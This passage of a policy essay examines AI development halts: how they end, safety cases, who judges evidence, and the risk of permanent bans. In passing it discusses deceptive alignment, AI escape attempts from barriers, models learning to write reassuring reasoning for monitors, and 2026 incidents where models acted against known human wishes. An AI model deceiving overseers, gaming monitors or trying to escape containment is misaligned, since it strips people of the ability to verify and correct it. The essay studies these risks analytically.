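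A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with much weaker models than they have now. A halt now that spared existing models would also allow more experiments like Anthropic's with faulty environments, provided they stayed within the limit on further training. Belrose's argument is therefore somewhat weaker than it was, but it would regain its strength if the most important problems appeared only in models more capable than any that exist.

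Belrose would also oppose a global pause that worked, because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. In the comments on her essay, she put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent if such a pause succeeded, and the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 or 2 per cent. If those numbers are right, a successful pause is clearly a bad idea. But neither is based on measurements, and a reader who reversed them would reach the opposite conclusion.

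### When fear sets the timetable

A frightened government would have little time for any of this. The draft treaty assumes that countries have trained inspectors, prepared buildings and begun tracking large clusters before it takes effect. Without that preparation, they could not monitor every cluster above 10,000 chips from the first day.

Some evidence suggests that haste produces poorly chosen rules, such as the order that barred only foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. Officials who are short of time may also pick whatever target is easiest to find, such as data centres. These are only a few cases, and cautious governments also write bad rules.

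Fear could also help, because it might supply the political will that Scher and Thiergart say can make up for missing technology. A government that refuses foreign inspectors in ordinary times might admit them after a disaster. A reader commenting on *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* suggests that good outcomes involving government begin when the government "gets scared and gets serious", and that AI then helps it become more reasonable. This is a guess, and the second step would need AI that people could trust, which they would lack if alignment were unsolved.

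Some of the preparation doesn't require anyone to be frightened. Scher and colleagues suggest that America and China begin with emergency hotlines, joint research on verification and advance notice of large training runs. These steps are much less burdensome than a halt and would be useful even if one never happened.

If governments don't prepare, a sudden halt will probably have to be cruder. A government unable to verify that a running chip is only answering questions might have to shut down the AI services that hospitals and businesses use, along with the training runs it fears.

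## How a halt ends

A halt on AI can end when someone shows that it is safe to resume, when a deadline passes, or when people stop supporting or obeying it. It can also become permanent.

| Ending | What would bring it about | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody demonstrates safety** | Research that meets the exit condition | The judge named in the condition |
| **A deadline passes** | Time | Whoever set the date, unless somebody extends it |
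| **Support or compliance decays** | Fading fear, mounting costs or cheating | Lawmakers, or the first party to break the halt |
| **The halt becomes permanent** | Repeated extensions, a condition nobody can meet, or a taboo | Often nobody in particular |

Real halts can have both an end date and a safety condition. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment work, and it will wait longer if that work isn't good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic controls both the date and the condition.

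### The safety case

Engineers in dangerous industries such as nuclear power already write *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe in a sealed laboratory may be dangerous on the open internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to development, so that a company would also have to justify training a model.

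A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not cause unacceptable harm", and breaks it into smaller claims that people can check. A company might argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, that barriers would hold even if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Tests of dangerous abilities would support the first argument, and attempts to break the barriers would support the second. The third needs evidence about the model's actual goals, which is the hardest to get.

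During its eleven-day pause in September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complications. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would, among other precautions, use their newest models to attack their own barriers, keep records that agents can't alter, and hide a model's reasoning from the software that scores it, so that the model doesn't learn to write reassuring thoughts. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the model's later use.

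By November OpenAI had started using safety cases itself and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release. For training, it relied mostly on barriers and monitoring because, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". A safety case of this kind can end a halt on training while alignment is unsolved. That may be reasonable for a model the barriers can hold, but the argument is much weaker for superintelligence, which would be better at finding ways out and would be of little use while sealed in.

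An older type of exit condition has a similar limit. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises by developers to have specific protections in place if a model has a given dangerous ability, and to delay development if necessary until the protections are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that consumers couldn't easily get such help from it. People can agree to these commitments without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. But someone has to know which protections would be enough, and nobody knows that for a superintelligence with goals of its own.

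### Evidence about a system nobody may build

If a halt forbids building a superintelligence, researchers can't test one to show that it would be safe. They can develop theory, study weaker models and test barriers, but they then have to argue that the results would carry over to a superintelligence.

Weaker models are the obvious place to start testing, and failures in them can reveal real problems. Successes are harder to interpret, since a method may work only because a weak model can't recognise a test or plan around it. Feakins works through a safety case about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well to hide other goals, and draws on theoretical "sketches" by earlier researchers. In March 2026, then, the published material for the most worrying case still consisted largely of outlines.

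Even honest test results support only modest claims. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without trying to escape, its true rate of escape attempts is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million tasks without an attempt. If companies then gave the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean ten attempts a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same in both.

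Authorities could instead lift a halt in stages. They might allow training runs three times as large as before, study the resulting models for a year, and then decide on the next step. Each safety case would have to go only slightly beyond the existing evidence. This seems more practical than waiting for proof that a system nobody has seen is safe, but it means accepting some risk before anyone has shown that all the stages are safe. A small increase in training might also produce a large increase in ability, which people might discover only afterwards.

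### Who judges the evidence

At the leading companies, most of the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company or oversee it. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* describes Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind's internal safety councils and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Even if these people are conscientious, their companies lose money and may lose their lead while a model is held back. Kasirzadeh (2024) warned in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that companies needed to be held accountable when they wrongly classified a dangerous model as safe. She also pointed out that hiring people to attack a model has basic limits as a test because they may miss important problems.

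Other judges could gain from keeping a halt in place. The public would blame a regulator for a disaster but would rarely notice a cure that arrived ten years late. An agency created to run a halt would lose much of its purpose when the halt ended, and a trailing country would benefit if the leading country had to keep waiting. These interests are a good reason to want more than one judge, though they don't make a judgement wrong.

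Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals would give outsiders more say. Government bodies or accredited third parties would test models and audit developers, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. Authorities could block training or release if a model failed safety standards suited to its abilities. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

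The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubts that careful work by developers is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he calls even the practices Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he says OpenAI's guidelines might not be enough but would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out. He also welcomed a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body would depend less on any one company, but all three would still gain from ending a halt.

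In a better arrangement, the developer would write the safety case, pay a separate team to find faults in it, and leave the decision to someone with no stake in the outcome. It would also help to set the standard before anyone knows which company will meet it first. But Bostrom notes that officials could struggle to specify sensible criteria precisely enough, and a vague standard would give judges who have a stake plenty of room to favor their own interests.

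### What happens if nobody decides

A deadline is easier to negotiate than a safety standard because it doesn't require agreement about safety. It also protects against a halt that continues only because nobody gets round to ending it. But AI may be just as dangerous when the deadline arrives.

How a halt ends depends largely on whether it expires automatically. The ban on human cloning that an American commission proposed in 1997 would have expired unless lawmakers renewed it. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence would stay in force until lawmakers decided to end it. New laws are hard to pass, so whichever side needs one would be at a serious disadvantage.

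Amodei proposes that each time a company builds a much more capable model, it should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the next one. The authorities could extend the wait. Even if all the other work took no time, this would limit an intelligence explosion to four to six such steps a year. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety research once it has confirmed that this is safe.

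Without a deadline or a workable safety test, a halt may lose support. If voters lose interest, lawmakers can lift it openly and keep some inspections. The outcome is worse if compliance declines first, because careful developers may go on obeying a halt that reckless ones ignore. Both can happen even if the danger has not changed. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium game, two equal states can stop pausing because one of them has become less afraid.

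### Barnett's argument that a pause could last indefinitely

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who ask for a temporary pause might get an indefinite one. By this he meant legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for at least ten years longer than an unregulated market would, with no predictable end. He put the chance of this at between 10 and 50 per cent. His argument has four main premises:

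1. A temporary halt can become a lasting one through new laws, repeated extensions or rules so strict that they amount to a ban.
2. An AI system might hide its intentions, so nobody may be able to prove strictly that one is safe, perhaps for decades or even centuries.
3. An overhang grows during the halt, so resuming looks more dangerous each year.
4. People with other reasons to oppose AI, such as protecting jobs, will help to keep the halt going.

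The second premise is a strong objection to requiring proof, but a weaker one to requiring a safety case, which only has to show that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI ended its own pauses with much less than proof. The fourth premise already has some support from the coalition against data centres.

Barnett also argued that an indefinite pause would need worldwide enforcement:

1. A country that built advanced AI while others abstained could become immensely rich.
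2. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, which offer a country much smaller gains.
3. Training keeps getting cheaper. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, and better methods have reduced the amount needed. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, prices might be back to their old level in about a decade.
4. Governments would therefore have to stop more and more people from doing research and sharing ideas.
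5. Beyond a few decades, this would probably take a world government and plausibly a police state.

He thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, based on an estimate of the computing done by the human brain. The main limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is also 10²⁴ operations, so if he is right, it would eventually be too high.

Barnett admitted that his conclusion was uncertain, and he would accept a police state if a catastrophe were clearly imminent. He thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too abstract, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality. That reason looks weaker since the break-ins of 2026, because a model can understand what people want and still do something else.

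One reader objected that governments and voters would give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. This shows that large-scale repression is possible, but not that free countries would adopt it to stop AI. If the reader is right, a halt that needed a police state would end through lost support or cheating.

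### Heninger's boring future

Jeffrey Heninger, who collected cases of resisted technologies for AI Impacts, thinks Barnett and others expect too much drama. He imagines that somebody told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power stations until 2023 might predict a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. In fact, regulators made reactors too expensive to build, and the rest of the economy kept growing, perhaps a little more slowly.

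Heninger disputes several of Barnett's premises. He argues that politicians have only other people's word that AI would make their country rich, and that people make grand promises about many technologies. He also argues that research doesn't easily move to a country that ignores international rules, because it depends on money, skilled people and stable institutions. He also expects better training methods to arrive much more slowly once investors and researchers leave the field.

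We can check that last prediction against the draft treaty, which lets anyone do a training run of less than 10²² operations without approval. The table shows how long it would take for better methods to make such a run as effective as a run of 10²⁴ operations at the start of the halt.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Time until the small run is as effective |
|---|---|
| **Threefold** | 4 years |
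| **1.5-fold** | 11 years |
| **1.1-fold** | 48 years |

If methods keep improving at their recent pace, governments would need much more intrusive controls within a few years, as Barnett fears. If improvement nearly stops, ordinary regulation might be enough for about half a century. Nobody has measured how fast methods improve under a ban, so the disagreement can't yet be settled.

Heninger's history also has limits. Americans who did without new reactors could burn coal and gas, but advanced AI might have no close substitute. He concedes that AI is unusually easy to copy, and that most of his evidence covers pauses of about 50 years. He finds that evidence useful for thinking about a century but much less useful for a thousand years, when he thinks persuading each new generation would matter more than force.

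### Would a ban stay locked in?

In 2023, Bostrom warned that fear might prevent advanced AI forever. In response, Mowshowitz put the chance at 1 to 10 per cent, assuming that such AI isn't extremely hard to build and that civilisation survives for at least a few decades. He doubts that cultures stay committed to one choice for very long. He also remarked that some people claim both that nobody can stop AI and that a little too much worry could stop it for good.

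Bostrom has since described how people who want superintelligence might postpone it forever, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Suppose people multiply the value of an event *t* years away by 1/(1 + *t*), and a launch brings a risk they count as 1 on the day and benefits they count as 1.5 that arrive a year later. Ten years before the launch, the benefits weigh 0.125 and the risk 0.091, so they plan to go ahead. On the day, the benefits weigh 0.75 and the risk 1, so they postpone. The same thing happens on the next date.

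A halt could also continue indefinitely if the people deciding whether to end it are always healthy and fairly young. They can wait a few decades, and by then others like them will have taken over. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He is more worried about a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion. Enforcement strong enough to prevent violations could therefore also make a halt hard to end.

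### How bad would "never" be?

Philosophers often define an *existential catastrophe* as an event that destroys humanity or permanently and drastically reduces what it could achieve. If the best futures require superintelligence, a ban could count as one even if it killed nobody, but only if later generations could never lift it. Few people in this debate want a permanent ban. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want superintelligence eventually, after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to build it safely.

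They disagree about how bad the loss would be. Mowshowitz agrees that never building superintelligence would be tragic, but considers human extinction far worse. If he had to choose between building it soon and never building it, he would accept a risk of extinction somewhat above 2 per cent but far below 50. One of his readers added that superintelligence shouldn't get full credit for preventing other disasters, because people might prevent many of them without it.

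Barnett gives more weight to people who are already alive. Bostrom's 2003 argument implied that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett objects that this treats living people as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation would still have values worth spreading after such a wait. Even a short delay can matter greatly to individuals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, though he still wants AI to advance more slowly.

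An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on this dispute. Let extinction be worth 0 and a good future with superintelligence 1, and let *S* be the value of a future without it. Suppose launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. A halt would lower that to 5 per cent but has a probability *p* of becoming permanent. Ignoring deaths during the wait, the halt is better when

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × 0.95 > 0.80.

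| Value of a future without superintelligence (*S*) | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent halt |
|---|---|
| **0, as bad as extinction** | 16% |
| **0.1** | 18% |
| **0.5** | 33% |
| **0.9** | 100% |

With these numbers, even someone who thinks a permanent ban is as bad as extinction should accept a halt if its chance of becoming permanent is below 16 per cent. But this depends on the halt making AI much safer. If the halt lowered the risk only from 20 per cent to 19, the limit for an *S* of 0.1 would fall from 18 per cent to about 1. The case for risking a permanent halt is therefore weak if safety research is likely to fail, unless a future without superintelligence would be nearly as good as one with it.

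### Experts on a moratorium for digital minds

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* about *digital minds*, computer systems capable of subjective experience. One question was whether a moratorium until 2040 on creating them would be good. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5, and only 8 of the 65 people who answered thought it would be bad.

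Supporters of the moratorium wanted time to prepare institutions and learn how to give digital minds good lives. They also thought waiting would sacrifice little, since people could keep using AI that has no experiences. Critics feared that governments might extend the moratorium indefinitely, which would be a great loss if many digital minds would have had lives worth living. They also warned that an overhang could bring huge numbers of digital minds into existence at once when the moratorium ended, before anyone had practice living with a few.

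The experts were told to ignore whether anyone could enforce the moratorium, and the sample probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds important. The survey had no question about how likely the moratorium was to become permanent. The survey is evidence that informed people can worry about permanence and still favour a halt with an end date, but the halt covered only one kind of computer system, not advanced AI as a whole.

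### Does the cause of a halt predict its end?

Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials impose it for practical reasons than if a mass movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. This is plausible, because officials can lift a technical rule when the evidence changes, but they could lose their jobs if they tried to lift a ban backed by a taboo.

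Fear can fade while the danger remains, as it did with leaded petrol, or persist despite evidence of safety, as it has with genetically modified crops in Europe. Fear of AI might persist even if researchers solved alignment, because most voters would have to take the researchers' word for it.

How long a halt lasts may depend less on why it began than on whether someone has the job of ending it. The mayor's alarm in Cambridge led to a halt of about seven months, while the halt on edited embryos, which scientists began for careful reasons, has lasted more than ten years. Cambridge had a review board with a deadline, but nobody has the job of deciding when society has reached a consensus on edited embryos. Two cases can't establish this explanation, and editing a future child also raises moral objections that a laboratory doesn't.

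AI halts have so far provided little evidence about how a halt ends. Those that ended did so within weeks or a few months, which left little time for fear to fade or become a taboo.
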